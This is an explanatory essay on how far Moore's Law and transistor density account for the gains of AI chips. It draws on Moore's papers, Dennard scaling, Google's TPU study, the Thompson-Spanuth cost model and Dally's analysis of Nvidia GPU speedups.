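# Does Moore's Law Apply to Special-Purpose Chips, and How Much Does Deep Learning Depend on It?

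## What does Moore's Law say, and what makes a chip special-purpose?

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip, at the lowest cost per transistor, doubles about every two years. Transistors are the tiny electrical switches that perform a chip's computations. Deep learning, the method behind most current AI, runs on chips that have become faster partly because they have more transistors and partly because they are better designed for this one kind of work. Some argue that Moore's Law matters little to AI if better design can supply the gains. Whether they are right depends on what the law covers and how AI chips use their transistors.

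### What Moore wrote

Gordon Moore ran research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor when he first published the trend now called Moore's Law, in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). Putting more components (transistors, resistors, diodes) on one piece of silicon spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, so each gets cheaper. Past some point, too many of the circuits come out defective and the cost per component rises again. Moore estimated that in 1965 components were cheapest on a circuit with 50 of them, and he observed that this number had been doubling roughly every year. He expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much as in 1965, and 65,000 by 1975. He had little evidence for this projection, which extended a line through five points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer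 History Museum's *1965*.

The trend had held for ten years when Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the roughly 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into its sources. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32. Together those make 640, which left a factor of about 100 for what Moore called "device and circuit cleverness", meaning layouts that wasted less of the chip on isolation and wiring. He thought such cleverness could add at most another factor of four, so he predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. The familiar two-year figure comes from this paper, although many later accounts date it to 1965.

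The 1975 curve also differs slightly from the 1965 one because it tracks the most complex circuits on the market, regardless of which size is cheapest. It shows that design was part of Moore's Law from the start, and the largest part by Moore's own figures. But this design work fitted more components into a given area. Moore's count does not measure how much useful work each component does.

### Four quantities under one name

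People now use "Moore's Law" for at least four quantities: transistor density (transistors per square millimetre of chip), cost per transistor (what the manufacturer pays to make each one), chip speed (operations per second), and price-performance (chip speed per dollar of the chip's price). Moore himself wrote about the first two.

For decades all four improved together, so people had little reason to distinguish them. But Asterisk magazine reported in 2023 that while the density of the best chips was still growing exponentially, cost per transistor had stopped falling in 2011, with the 28nm process node. (A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing. Its number once referred to a length on the chip but is now only a label.) The cost figure is an estimate by a consultancy, International Business Strategies. If it is right, the original version of Moore's Law, which included a condition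 about cost, ended more than a decade ago, while the version about density continued.

Speed and price-performance can also change at different rates from transistor count, because they depend on what each transistor does as well as on how many there are. Huang's law, the claim that the performance of graphics chips on AI work more than doubles every year, is only about speed.

### Why clock speeds stalled

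A chip works in steps, and its clock speed is the number of steps per second. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors brought faster clocks almost automatically. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) set out the rule that explains why, describing how a transistor behaves when engineers shrink it in fixed proportions.

Suppose they divide every dimension, and the voltage too, by a factor *k*. Then *k*² times as many transistors fit in the same area, and each can switch *k* times as fast. The energy of one switch is proportional to the transistor's capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) times the square of the voltage. Capacitance falls by *k* and the squared voltage by *k*², so the energy falls by *k*³. This gives:

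power per area = transistors per area × energy per switch × switches per second = *k*² × 1/*k*³ × *k* = 1

With *k* at about 1.4, a new generation has twice the transistors, each 1.4 times faster, and the chip gets no hotter. Moore had already remarked in 1965 that shrinking a circuit allowed higher speed at the same power per unit area. This matters because a computer must shed all the power it draws as heat, as fast as it draws it, as the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains.

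The rule failed because the voltage could not keep falling as the rule required. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, traces this failure to leakage, the current that flows through a transistor even when its gate voltage is below the threshold that turns it on. Leakage grows exponentially as engineers lower the threshold, at a rate that depends on temperature and not on the transistor's size, so there is a practical limit to how low the threshold can go. With the threshold fixed, lowering the supply voltage saves energy but makes the chip slower. From the 130nm node onward, the supply voltage fell slowly, if at all.

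If the voltage stays fixed, energy per switch falls only by a factor of *k*. The same formula then gives power per area as *k*² × 1/*k* × *k* = *k*², so it doubles with each generation if clock speed rises as before. Even if clock speed stays the same, power per area grows by a factor of 1.4. Designers had little room to absorb this increase because power density had already risen about thirtyfold, according to Horowitz and colleagues, mainly because designers had raised clock speeds much faster than transistors were improving.

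Chipmakers stopped raising clock speeds mainly because of power, according to the National Research Council. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* compares two Intel processors from before and after the change. A Pentium 4 from 2004 had about 125 million transistors and a power rating of 115 watts. A later Core i7 had about 1.4 billion transistors, a rating of 88 watts and an only marginally faster clock, at 4.4GHz. Forecasters had expected clock speeds of around 30GHz by 2010.

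The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that transistor counts could not have grown for decades without Dennard scaling, because the heat from the added transistors would eventually have melted the chip. That seems right for those decades, but counts kept rising after Dennard scaling failed, and designers gave up faster clock speeds instead.

The Core i7 used its extra transistors for more units working in parallel, namely four processor cores and built-in graphics. Horowitz and colleagues point out that two units at half speed can do the work of one at full speed with less power, if the work can be divided between them. They also note that specialised hardware can improve both speed and energy use because it avoids some of the overhead of general-purpose hardware. Neural networks turned out to be unusually well suited to both parallel and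 specialised hardware.

### Why a neural network is mostly matrix multiplication

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum, such as replacing a negative value with zero. A layer is a set of neurons that share the same inputs, and its outputs become the inputs of the next layer. Training means finding good values for the weights, and inference means using the trained network, for instance to transcribe a sentence.

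Take a layer of two neurons with two inputs each, and run two examples through it at once.

| | Example A: inputs 5, 7 | Example B: inputs 6, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1: weights 1, 2 | 1×5 + 2×7 = 19 | 1×6 + 2×8 = 22 |
| Neuron 2: weights 3, 4 | 3×5 + 4×7 = 43 | 3×6 + 4×8 = 50 |

This table is the product of two 2-by-2 matrices, one of weights and one of inputs. Computing it takes eight multiplications, and hardware normally pairs each one with an addition to a running total. Engineers call that pair a multiply-accumulate and count it as two operations, so the example takes 16 operations. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes 2*n*³ operations, or two billion when *n* = 1,000. The simple function at the end needs only one step per output. This is why Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) can say in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the core of AI work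 reduces to multiplying matrices and vectors.

None of the four sums in the table depends on another, so four units could compute them at the same time. A product of two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices has a million such independent sums. Only the next layer has to wait for the results. Every example in the batch also uses the same weights, so a chip can fetch a weight from memory once and use it many times.

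A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single operation on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measures an amount of work and FLOP/s measures speed, but writers use "flops" for both. Asterisk gives the total compute of a training run as training time × number of chips × peak FLOP/s of each chip × utilisation, which is the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice. A thousand chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, running for 30 days at 40% utilisation, perform about 10²⁴ FLOP.

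A speed in FLOP/s also means little without its number format, which is how many bits represent each number and how the chip uses them. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 uses 16, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. Shorter formats are less precise, but they need less memory and smaller circuits, so a chip of the same size can do more arithmetic. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that multiplying 8-bit integers can take a sixth of the energy and chip area of multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers. It found that 8-bit integers were usually good enough for inference, while virtually all training at that time used floating point.

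### How a CPU, a GPU and a TPU spend their transistors

A special-purpose chip gives up flexibility to run a narrow class of computations faster or more efficiently. For a long time, this was rarely worthwhile. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, explains that while Moore's Law and Dennard scaling both held, the next general-purpose chip could quickly overtake a specialised one, and a new chip took two to three years and tens of millions of dollars to develop. Projects to build neural network hardware in the 1980s and 1990s died out for lack of a market.

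The general-purpose chip is the central processing unit (CPU), which has to run any program, including those in which each step depends on the result of the last. Much of a CPU's circuitry therefore serves to keep a few streams of instructions moving. Caches hold copies of recently used data close by, and other circuits fetch data before the program needs it or start later instructions while earlier ones wait. Matrix multiplication gains little from most of this because its steps follow a fixed order. It needs many multipliers and a steady supply of numbers.

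Engineers developed the graphics processing unit, or GPU, to draw images, but it happened to suit neural networks because both tasks involve doing the same arithmetic on many pieces of data. Researchers began to train neural networks on GPUs in the 2000s. Hooker notes that a well-known 2012 experiment in recognising cats used 16,000 CPU cores, and that a year later another team solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

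A modern GPU from Nvidia, the dominant maker, has many processor blocks, each with many small arithmetic cores. The cores in a block run the same instruction on different data, so they share the overhead of handling it. In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, units that only multiply small matrices. As Del Sozzo and colleagues describe, the first version multiplied two 4-by-4 matrices with 64 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle, the *n*³ operations that the task requires. Later versions take larger matrices and shorter number formats, down to four bits in the 2024 generation. Datacenter GPUs still have ordinary cores that run scientific simulations and other parallel programs.

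Google's tensor processing unit, or TPU, gave up much more flexibility. In 2013 the company projected that three minutes of voice search per user per day would force it to double its datacenters if it relied on ordinary CPUs. It designed and deployed the first TPU, a chip for inference only, in 15 months. At its centre sits a grid of 256 by 256 multiply-accumulate units. The weights sit in the grid while the inputs flow in from one side, and each unit adds its product to a sum that moves on through the grid. This avoids a trip to the on-chip memory for every operation, which matters because reading a large memory costs far more energy than arithmetic does. The chip has only about a dozen instructions. Data buffers take up 37% of its area, arithmetic 30% and control 2%, and Jouppi and colleagues note that control takes a much larger share of a CPU or GPU. They set the TPU beside the Intel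 CPU and Nvidia GPU in Google's datacenters at the time:

| | Intel Haswell CPU | Nvidia K80 GPU (one of its two chips) | First TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process node | 22nm | 28nm | 28nm |
| Clock speed | 2,300 MHz | 560 MHz | 700 MHz |
| Power rating | 145 W | 150 W | 75 W |
| Peak speed, trillion operations per second | 2.6 (8-bit integer) | 2.8 (floating point) | 92 (8-bit integer) |

The TPU's peak of 92 trillion operations per second comes from its grid of 65,536 units, each doing 2 operations per cycle at 700 million cycles per second. The chip reached this peak at less than a third of the CPU's clock speed, on an older node, and with at most half the CPU's area. On six of Google's inference programs, the TPU ran on average about 15 to 30 times faster than the CPU and GPU. Google made these measurements of its own chip, and part of the lead over the GPU comes from the TPU's shorter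 number format. The comparison covers only inference, and Google kept buying GPUs for training.

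## Does Moore's Law apply to special-purpose chips?

Manufacturers make AI chips on the same kinds of process node as other chips, so Moore's Law applies to their transistor density. It is a poor guide to their speed, because two chips on the same node can differ in speed by a factor of ten or more. It also affects whether anyone builds special-purpose chips, since they stay ahead of general-purpose chips for longer when general-purpose chips improve more slowly.

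### The case for ignoring Moore's Law

A writer who signs as Brian gives a compact version of the view that Moore's Law matters little to AI in *Diminishing returns in machine learning, part 1*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who want to do good effectively). Brian objects to people putting a lot of weight on the law when they argue about machine-learning hardware. The reasoning has four steps:

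1. Moore's Law measures transistor density.
2. Density mostly reflects materials science, meaning how small and compact manufacturers can make transistors.
3. Most of the improvement in machine-learning hardware has come from the way engineers organise specialised hardware to do many calculations in parallel.
4. This organisation is unrelated to progress in density.

Anyone who accepts all four should expect the trend in density to reveal little about how machine-learning hardware has improved or will improve.

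Brian supports step 3 with a short history. The switch from CPUs to GPUs immediately made machine learning several times faster. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a tool for programming its GPUs, and in 2014 it added cuDNN, a library for neural networks. Google made its TPUs public in 2016.

Much of this history is about software. Several layers of automatic translation turn an ordinary program into chip instructions, and Brian argues that the result is often orders of magnitude longer than code written by hand for the chip. Brian counts such hand-written code as a hardware improvement, while noting that some researchers would not. Counting it this way makes step 3 easier to defend, but people who cite Moore's Law usually mean only the chips.

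Step 1 matches the most common modern use of the term. Step 2 is a little too narrow, since Moore credited design with the largest part of the growth up to 1975. Step 3 could well be true, but the post does not test it. A test would need to break down the gains by cause, and the post's benchmarks only compare whole chips. Brian also warns that the data are far from complete.

Step 4 seems wrong, because parallel hardware needs many arithmetic units and each one takes up transistors. A chip's speed is roughly the number of its transistors multiplied by the useful work each does per second. Better organisation raises the work per transistor, while higher density raises the number of transistors that fit. If better organisation makes each transistor ten times as useful and density doubles, the chip becomes 20 times as fast. Most of that gain comes from organisation, but without the extra density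 the chip would be only half as fast. So step 3 can be true even though density matters a great deal.

### Where the transistors in AI chips come from

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a larger wafer, and a modern GPU can combine several dies in one package. Its transistor count is the product of three numbers:

transistors per GPU = density × area of each die × number of dies

Only density depends on how closely manufacturers can pack transistors. The table below applies the formula to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of datacenter GPUs (2024) and its successor, Rubin (2026). NVIDIA gives the transistor and die counts in *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*. Rubin's die area comes from HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*, and Rubin's node comes from Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*. Blackwell's die area is an assumption, but it should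 be about the same as Rubin's because both generations use dies of about the largest size that manufacturers can produce.

| | Blackwell | Rubin | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process node | TSMC 4NP | TSMC N3P (3nm) | newer node |
| Transistors | 208 billion | 336 billion | × 1.6 |
| Dies per package | 2 | 2 | none |
| Area of each die | about 800 mm² | about 800 mm² | about none |
| Density, per mm² | about 130 million | about 210 million | × 1.6 |

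On these figures, nearly all of the increase from Blackwell to Rubin came from density. An increase of 60% in about two years means doubling in roughly three years, somewhat slower than Moore's two. The estimate is rough because the areas are rounded, and one generation may not be typical.

Over a longer period, larger and more numerous dies contributed more to the growth in transistor count. The K80, the Nvidia GPU that Google compared with its first TPU, had two dies of 561 mm² each, but only a relatively slow link connected them, and Jouppi and colleagues reported their results per die. Rubin's two dies work as one GPU and together have about 2.9 times the area of one K80 die. At Rubin's density, a die the size of the K80's would hold about 118 billion transistors, compared with 336 billion on Rubin's two larger dies. Any growth beyond that factor of 2.9 came from density.

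Larger chips supplied a factor of about 20 in Moore's 1975 breakdown of growth, but the dies in the biggest AI chips cannot get much larger. The equipment that patterns a chip projects light through a mask called a reticle, which limits the area of a single die. Nvidia's dies were often close to this limit when the company moved to two dies with Blackwell, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Nvidia also describes Rubin's dies as "reticle limited" in *Inside NVIDIA Rubin GPU Architecture*.

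Designers can still add more dies, but this probably should not count as Moore's Law. Moore counted the components on one piece of silicon, and by that count Rubin has 168 billion transistors per die. His original argument was also about cost, and a second die needs as much silicon as the first, so adding it does not in itself make each transistor cheaper.

The nodes themselves have also become slightly specialised. Nvidia's early datacenter GPUs used standard nodes such as 90nm, as Del Sozzo and colleagues report, whereas recent ones use versions tailored to Nvidia's chips. One of these is 4NP, from TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for other companies. But improving tailored nodes still depends on making transistors smaller. If TSMC and its competitors stopped increasing transistor density, AI chips would lose this source of additional transistors, as would all other chips.

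### Why transistor counts do not predict speed

An ideal test of how much organisation matters by itself would compare two chips with different designs but the same node and similar transistor counts. Google's first TPU and the K80 come close. Both use a 28nm node, and the TPU's die is at most about 60% as large as one K80 die. Google did not publish a transistor count, but the TPU probably has fewer transistors than the K80 die. The Intel Haswell CPU in the same comparison had the advantage of a newer node and a much larger die.

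| First TPU compared with | Speed per die | Performance per watt, including host | Performance per watt, excluding host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Haswell CPU (22nm) | 14.5 to 29.2 times | 17 to 34 times | 41 to 83 times |
| Nvidia K80 GPU (28nm) | 13.2 to 15.3 times | 14 to 16 times | 25 to 29 times |

The lower end of each range is an average that weights Google's six test programs equally, and the upper end weights them by how much Google used each one. The host is the ordinary CPU server that Google plugs its TPUs and GPUs into. The last column excludes the host's power, and Google used that comparison to justify building its own chip.

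If speed doubled every two years, a 14.5-fold increase would take nearly eight years. The TPU achieved that speedup with an older node than the CPU's. A prediction of these three chips' speeds based on their nodes and areas would therefore have put them in the wrong order.

Much of the difference comes from what Google chose to put on the chip. The TPU's short number format left room for more than 25 times as many multipliers as the K80 die has. The TPU also leaves out circuits that make a CPU or GPU faster on average but make the time for any one task less predictable. Predictability mattered because people were waiting for the answers. For one program, developers required that 99% of responses arrive within 7 milliseconds. Under that limit, the CPU reached 42% of its maximum output, the GPU 37%, and the TPU 80%.

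The advantage also varied between programs. The TPU was no faster than the K80 on one program and 60 times as fast on another. Four of the six programs spent much of their time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that giving the TPU the same type of memory as the K80 would make it about two to three times as fast on average, even after allowing for communication with the host. They assumed the same 28nm process, so the whole improvement would have come from design.

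These results probably overstate the benefit of specialisation in general. The CPU ran the programs in floating point, although it can also use 8-bit integers. Google's engineers converted only one program to 8-bit integers on the CPU, and it then ran about 3.5 times as fast. If the others gained as much, the TPU would be only about 4 to 8 times as fast as the CPU. The comparison with the K80 also favoured the TPU, because the K80's design suits large batches of work without tight time limits. A newer Nvidia GPU, the 16nm P40, had a peak of 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about half the TPU's. It became available too late for the comparison, and nobody had measured how much of its peak it would reach under Google's time limits.

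Brian suspects that Google's figures are "somewhat exaggerated or cherry-picked", since a company with such a large lead over Nvidia would surely have drastically expanded production of its chips. It is reasonable to doubt that the lead lasted, and the P40's peak suggests that the gap was already narrowing. But the measurements cover only inference and only one GPU from 2015, and a large lead is plausible in that case. Brian's doubt is also odd because the TPU is some of the best evidence for step 3 of the argument.

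Transistor counts are no better at predicting speed within a single company's line of GPUs. Rubin has 1.6 times as many transistors as Blackwell, and these are the peak speeds that NVIDIA reports for the two, in trillions of operations per second:

| Type of arithmetic | Blackwell | Rubin | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4, for training | 10,000 | 35,000 | × 3.5 |
| FP32, on ordinary cores | 80 | 130 | × 1.6 |
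| FP64, on ordinary cores | 40 | 33 | × 0.8 |

FP64 uses 64 bits per number and matters mostly for scientific simulations. Rubin has more transistors, but Nvidia used few of them for FP64. It used many more for the tensor cores, which now process twice as much data per clock cycle. FP32 speed on ordinary cores happened to grow at about the same rate as the transistor count. Moore's Law can therefore seem to predict the speed of AI chips quite well or to hardly matter, depending on whether one looks only at the FP32 row or only at FP4.

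All of these are theoretical peaks. They show that the same transistors can support very different speeds, but the gains in real programs will differ.

### When a special-purpose chip is worth building

Hooker explains that for decades special-purpose chips were rarely worth the cost of designing them, because general-purpose chips soon caught up. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, put this cost at about $30 million for a chip on an older node and about $80 million for one on the newest. Special-purpose chips also have a much smaller market than general-purpose chips, so manufacturers must spread the design cost over far fewer copies.

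Thompson and Spanuth modeled when a special-purpose chip pays off. A special-purpose chip is faster at first but more expensive. For the same price, a buyer could purchase several general-purpose chips one after another, each better than the last. The special-purpose chip is the better choice if it does more work than those chips over the whole period they would be in use.

Let *s* be the speed of the special-purpose chip compared with a general-purpose chip bought at the same time. Let *g* be the yearly improvement of general-purpose chips, and *T* the number of years that the series lasts. The two options are equally good when:

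*s* = ((1 + *g*)^*T* − 1) / (*T* × ln(1 + *g*))

The right-hand side is the average speed of the general-purpose chips over *T* years, relative to the first of them. The period *T* depends on the price of the special-purpose chip. Thompson and Spanuth assume that buyers use each general-purpose chip for four years and that either kind of chip costs $50 to manufacture. For a general-purpose chip, they add another $50 for its share of the fixed costs. For a special-purpose chip, this share is $30 million divided by the number of chips made, *N*. They also assume equal profit margins, which gives:

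*T* = 4 × (50 + 30,000,000 / *N*) / 100

Suppose a manufacturer produces 167,000 special-purpose chips, each ten times as fast as a current general-purpose chip. Each costs $230, including about $180 of the design cost, which is as much as 2.3 general-purpose chips. Used one after another, those general-purpose chips would last a little over nine years. If general-purpose chips improve by 48% a year, they match the special-purpose chip's speed after about six years and are nearly four times as fast as it by the end. Their average speed over the whole period is ten times that of the first general-purpose chip, so the buyer does equally well with either option. If the manufacturer produces fewer than 167,000 special-purpose chips, each costs more, and general-purpose chips are the better choice.

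If general-purpose chips improve by only 8% a year, they need about 30 years to catch up with the same special-purpose chip. Buyers can then accept a much higher price, and the break-even point falls to about 27,000 chips.

The table gives the number of chips needed to break even in other cases. Thompson and Spanuth calculated the columns for 48% and 8%, and the middle column applies their formula to a rate of 22%.

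| Initial speed advantage | General-purpose chips improve 48% a year | 22% a year | 8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 39,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 74,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 278,000 | 81,000 |

The 48% and 8% rates are US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates of the yearly improvement in processors' performance per dollar in 2000–2004 and 2008–2013. The drop may depend on how improvement is measured. On a standard test of processor speed, which ignores price, yearly improvement fell from 52% before 2005 to 22% afterwards. Even at 22%, the break-even volume is less than half what it is at 48%, so the finding that slower improvement lowers the break-even volume does not depend on the 8% estimate.

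The exact numbers are less reliable, especially in the last column. If a company makes only 27,000 chips, each costs about $1,160, the price of almost 12 general-purpose chips. The model then compares the two options over 46 years, longer than anyone will run a chip. The thresholds also rise in proportion to the design cost, so at $80 million the figure of 27,000 becomes 72,000. However, the model leaves out electricity, and special-purpose chips tend to use less of it for the same work. This could make a large difference for a company like Google, which runs its chips around the clock.

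The basic version of the model also leaves out the cost of rewriting software. Thompson and Spanuth estimate this at $11 per line, which adds about $1 million for a program with 100,000 lines and about $500 million for one the size of Microsoft Office. Neural networks are unusually cheap to move to a new chip. The six programs in Google's TPU test were between 100 and 1,500 lines long, since most of what a neural network does depends on its weights. At that rate, even the longest would cost less than $20,000 to rewrite. The larger applications that use these programs can stay on the host CPU.

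### Did slower general-purpose chips lead to AI chips?

The model suggests that special-purpose chips become more attractive as ordinary processors gain less from Moore's Law. This does not show that the slowdown was necessary for the development of deep learning chips.

How much an application gains from a special-purpose chip depends on the calculations it performs. Thompson and Spanuth name four features that help: many calculations that can run in parallel, a predictable order, few trips to memory, and a tolerance for low precision. They reproduce Nvidia's figures for ten programs that suit GPUs. The gain over a CPU ranges from 5 times for a simulation of plasma physics to more than 35 times for AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. A database of bank transactions is a bad candidate. If an account holds $125 and two withdrawals of $100 arrive together,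 the computer must finish one before it can decide on the other. Climate modelling could benefit from its own chips, but there are too few climate modellers to pay for them.

Deep learning has such large gains and such an enormous market that it might have moved to special-purpose chips even if general-purpose ones had kept improving rapidly. Thompson and Spanuth place it, along with Bitcoin mining, among the applications that probably would have. Deep learning was also cheap to start on GPUs. Nearly every computer already had one to draw images, so buyers of graphics hardware had paid most of the design costs before AI researchers became important customers. The slowdown in general-purpose chips probably made the move faster and more complete, but it is hard to say by how much.

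Once users start switching to special-purpose chips, general-purpose chips may improve even more slowly. Their makers have fewer customers to pay for the next generation, and the slower improvement drives more customers away. Thompson and Spanuth call this a fragmenting cycle. The cost of making the most advanced chips was already rising quickly. A new factory cost about $7 billion, and the number of companies making these chips fell from 25 in the early 2000s to three by 2018.

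They expected special-purpose chips to suffer much less from a slowdown in transistor improvement, because such chips often do best on older and cheaper nodes. The first TPU fits this description, but Rubin, on a 3nm node, does not. The likely reason is production volume. At the design costs of 2018, the newest node added about $50 million to a project, which is about $1,850 per chip over 27,000 chips but $50 per chip over a million. As the market for AI chips grew, paying for the densest transistors became worthwhile, and the largest AI chips now depend more on further progress in density than the first TPU did.

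## Where did the gains of AI chips come from?

Nvidia credits most of the gains of its AI chips to design. It says that the peak speed of a single chip rose a thousandfold in about ten years, and that newer process nodes contributed a factor of only 2.5. That factor is plausible as a measure of how much the newer nodes reduced the energy each operation takes. But they also provided many more transistors, without which the design improvements would have gained much less.

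### Huang's law

At Nvidia's 2018 conference, chief executive Jensen Huang announced "a new law" of computing. According to The Chip Letter, a newsletter about computing history, his example was molecular simulation rather than AI. Nvidia's GPUs had made these simulations 25 times as fast in five years. Huang put the gain from Moore's Law over the same period at tenfold, though doubling every two years gives less than sixfold. The magazine IEEE Spectrum named the law after Huang, and the Wall Street Journal applied it to AI in 2020, defining it as performance more than doubling every two years. In the newspaper's data, speed on one kind of AI calculation grew 317-fold between November 2012 and May 2020, which means it doubled about every 11 months.

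Those data came from Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, who has since extended them. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a talk at the Hot Chips conference, compared the K20X of 2012 with the H100 of 2022. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) added the B200. The table gives peak speeds in trillions of operations per second. The nodes come from the lecture *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (Dally, 2026).

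| GPU | Node | Peak speed | Gain over the previous GPU | What the peak relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X (2012) | 28nm | 3.94 | | FP32 |
| M40 (2015) | 28nm | 6.84 | × 1.7 | FP32 |
| P100 (2016) | 16nm | 21.2 | × 3.1 | FP16 |
| V100 (2017) | 16nm | 125 | × 5.9 | FP16, tensor cores |
| Q8000 (2018) | 16nm | 261 | × 2.1 | 8-bit integers, tensor cores |
| A100 (2020) | 7nm | 1,248 | × 4.8 | 8-bit integers, tensor cores, sparsity |
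| H100 (2022) | 5nm | 4,000 | × 3.2 | FP8, tensor cores, sparsity |
| B200 (2024) | 4nm | 20,000 | × 5.0 | FP4, tensor cores, sparsity, two dies |

Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Dally divides the total gain among four causes, and adds a fifth for the B200 because it has two dies:

| Cause | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions (many operations in one) | 12.5 | 12.5 |
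| Process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Die size | | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 |
| Ratio of the peak speeds | 1,015 | 5,076 |

Both products closely match the rise in peak speed. This does not confirm the individual factors, since anyone who knows the total rise can adjust one factor to make the product match. Dally does not explain how he arrived at 12.5, and he may have obtained it this way.

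The M40 shows that Dally's list is incomplete. It was 1.7 times as fast as the K20X on the same node. Its figure should be for FP32, because Del Sozzo and colleagues date hardware support for FP16 to the next generation. The likely reasons for the speedup are a higher clock speed and more arithmetic units, neither of which is on the list.

The list covers only peak speeds, so it also leaves out software. Dally reports that in MLPerf, an industry benchmark for AI hardware, the H100 trained networks up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 had in its first results two and a half years earlier. Over the same period, better software alone made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast.

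### Why fewer bits make a chip faster

Power limits a chip's speed, so a chip that uses less energy per operation can do more operations per second. Dally therefore explains the gains from number formats and complex instructions mainly by the energy they save.

A chip multiplies two numbers much as people do long multiplication on paper. It combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other and adds up the results. Two 8-bit numbers need 64 combinations, and two 32-bit numbers need 1,024. The energy and area of a multiplier therefore grow roughly with the square of the number of bits. Going from 32 bits to 8 reduces both by a factor of about 1,024 / 64 = 16, the factor in Dally's list.

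Dally also presents figures for actual circuits on a 45nm node, and they fit this rule fairly well. A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule.

| Circuit | Energy (picojoules) | Area (square micrometres) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply, 8-bit integer | 0.2 | 282 |
| Multiply, 32-bit integer | 3.1 | 3,495 |
| Multiply, FP16 | 1.1 | 1,640 |
| Multiply, FP32 | 3.7 | 7,700 |
| Add, 8-bit integer | 0.03 | 36 |
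| Add, 32-bit integer | 0.1 | 137 |

The 32-bit integer multiplier uses about 16 times the energy and 12 times the area of the 8-bit one. For floating-point numbers, the rule that a multiplier's size grows with the square of the number of bits applies only to the bits that hold the digits, because the chip adds the exponents instead of multiplying them. FP32 has 24 such bits and FP16 has 11, counting one that each format implies without storing it. The FP32 multiplier should therefore be (24 / 11)², or 4.8, times as large as the FP16 one, and it is 4.7 times as large.

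A 32-bit adder, by contrast, takes only about four times the area of an 8-bit one, and the resources needed to store and move a number also grow in proportion to its length. Using shorter numbers therefore tends to improve a whole chip less than it improves the multipliers. Slides that Dally presented to the Association for Computing Machinery give the A100's peak without sparsity as 312 trillion operations per second in FP16, 624 trillion with 8-bit integers and 1,248 trillion with 4-bit integers. The speed doubles each time the number of bits is halved, which Del Sozzo and colleagues find is usually the case for Nvidia's tensor cores.

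By that rule, going from 32 bits to 8 makes a chip only 4 times as fast. The Next Platform (2023), a trade publication, used this figure in its report on another of Dally's talks. It divided the same thousandfold gain into 4 for number formats, 100 for architecture, and 2.5 for process and clock speed, which credits number formats with a factor of four less, and architecture with a factor of four more, than the earlier split did.

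Dally's two lists also follow different rules for number formats. He counts the step from 32 bits to 8 as a factor of 16, the square of the reduction in bits, but the step from 8 bits to 4 as only another factor of 2. In the 2026 lecture, he says this last step gained "almost 4x". With a factor of 4 there, the B200's list would multiply to 9,600, nearly twice the actual gain.

The two rules probably apply to different cases. The square rule describes how many more multipliers a designer can fit on a new chip, while the doubling rule describes what happens on a finished chip, whose wiring can deliver only a limited number of bits to the tensor cores in each clock cycle.

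### How matrix instructions spread the overhead

Before a GPU can calculate anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. Dally estimates that this takes about 30 picojoules of energy per instruction on a 45nm node. Multiplying two FP16 numbers and adding the result to a total takes 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead uses 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic.

Nvidia reduced this overhead by making each instruction do more. It first added an instruction that multiplies four pairs of numbers and sums the results. Then came the tensor core, whose first version does 64 multiply-adds with a single matrix instruction. With 30 picojoules of overhead in each case, the energy works out as follows:

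| Instruction | Operations | Energy for arithmetic | Energy with overhead | Energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single multiply-add | 2 | 1.5 | 31.5 | 15.8 |
| Four multiply-adds | 8 | 6 | 36 | 4.5 |
| 4-by-4 matrix multiply-add | 128 | 110 | 140 | 1.1 |

A chip that did the 64 multiply-adds one at a time would use about 2,000 picojoules, compared with 140 picojoules with the matrix instruction. The instruction therefore reduces energy use by a factor of about 14, close to the 12.5 in Dally's list.

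The overhead makes up about 21% of the energy used by this matrix instruction and 16% of that used by the later version for 8-bit integers. Dally puts it at about 11% for the GPUs Nvidia was shipping in 2026. Removing the remaining overhead would therefore save little energy.

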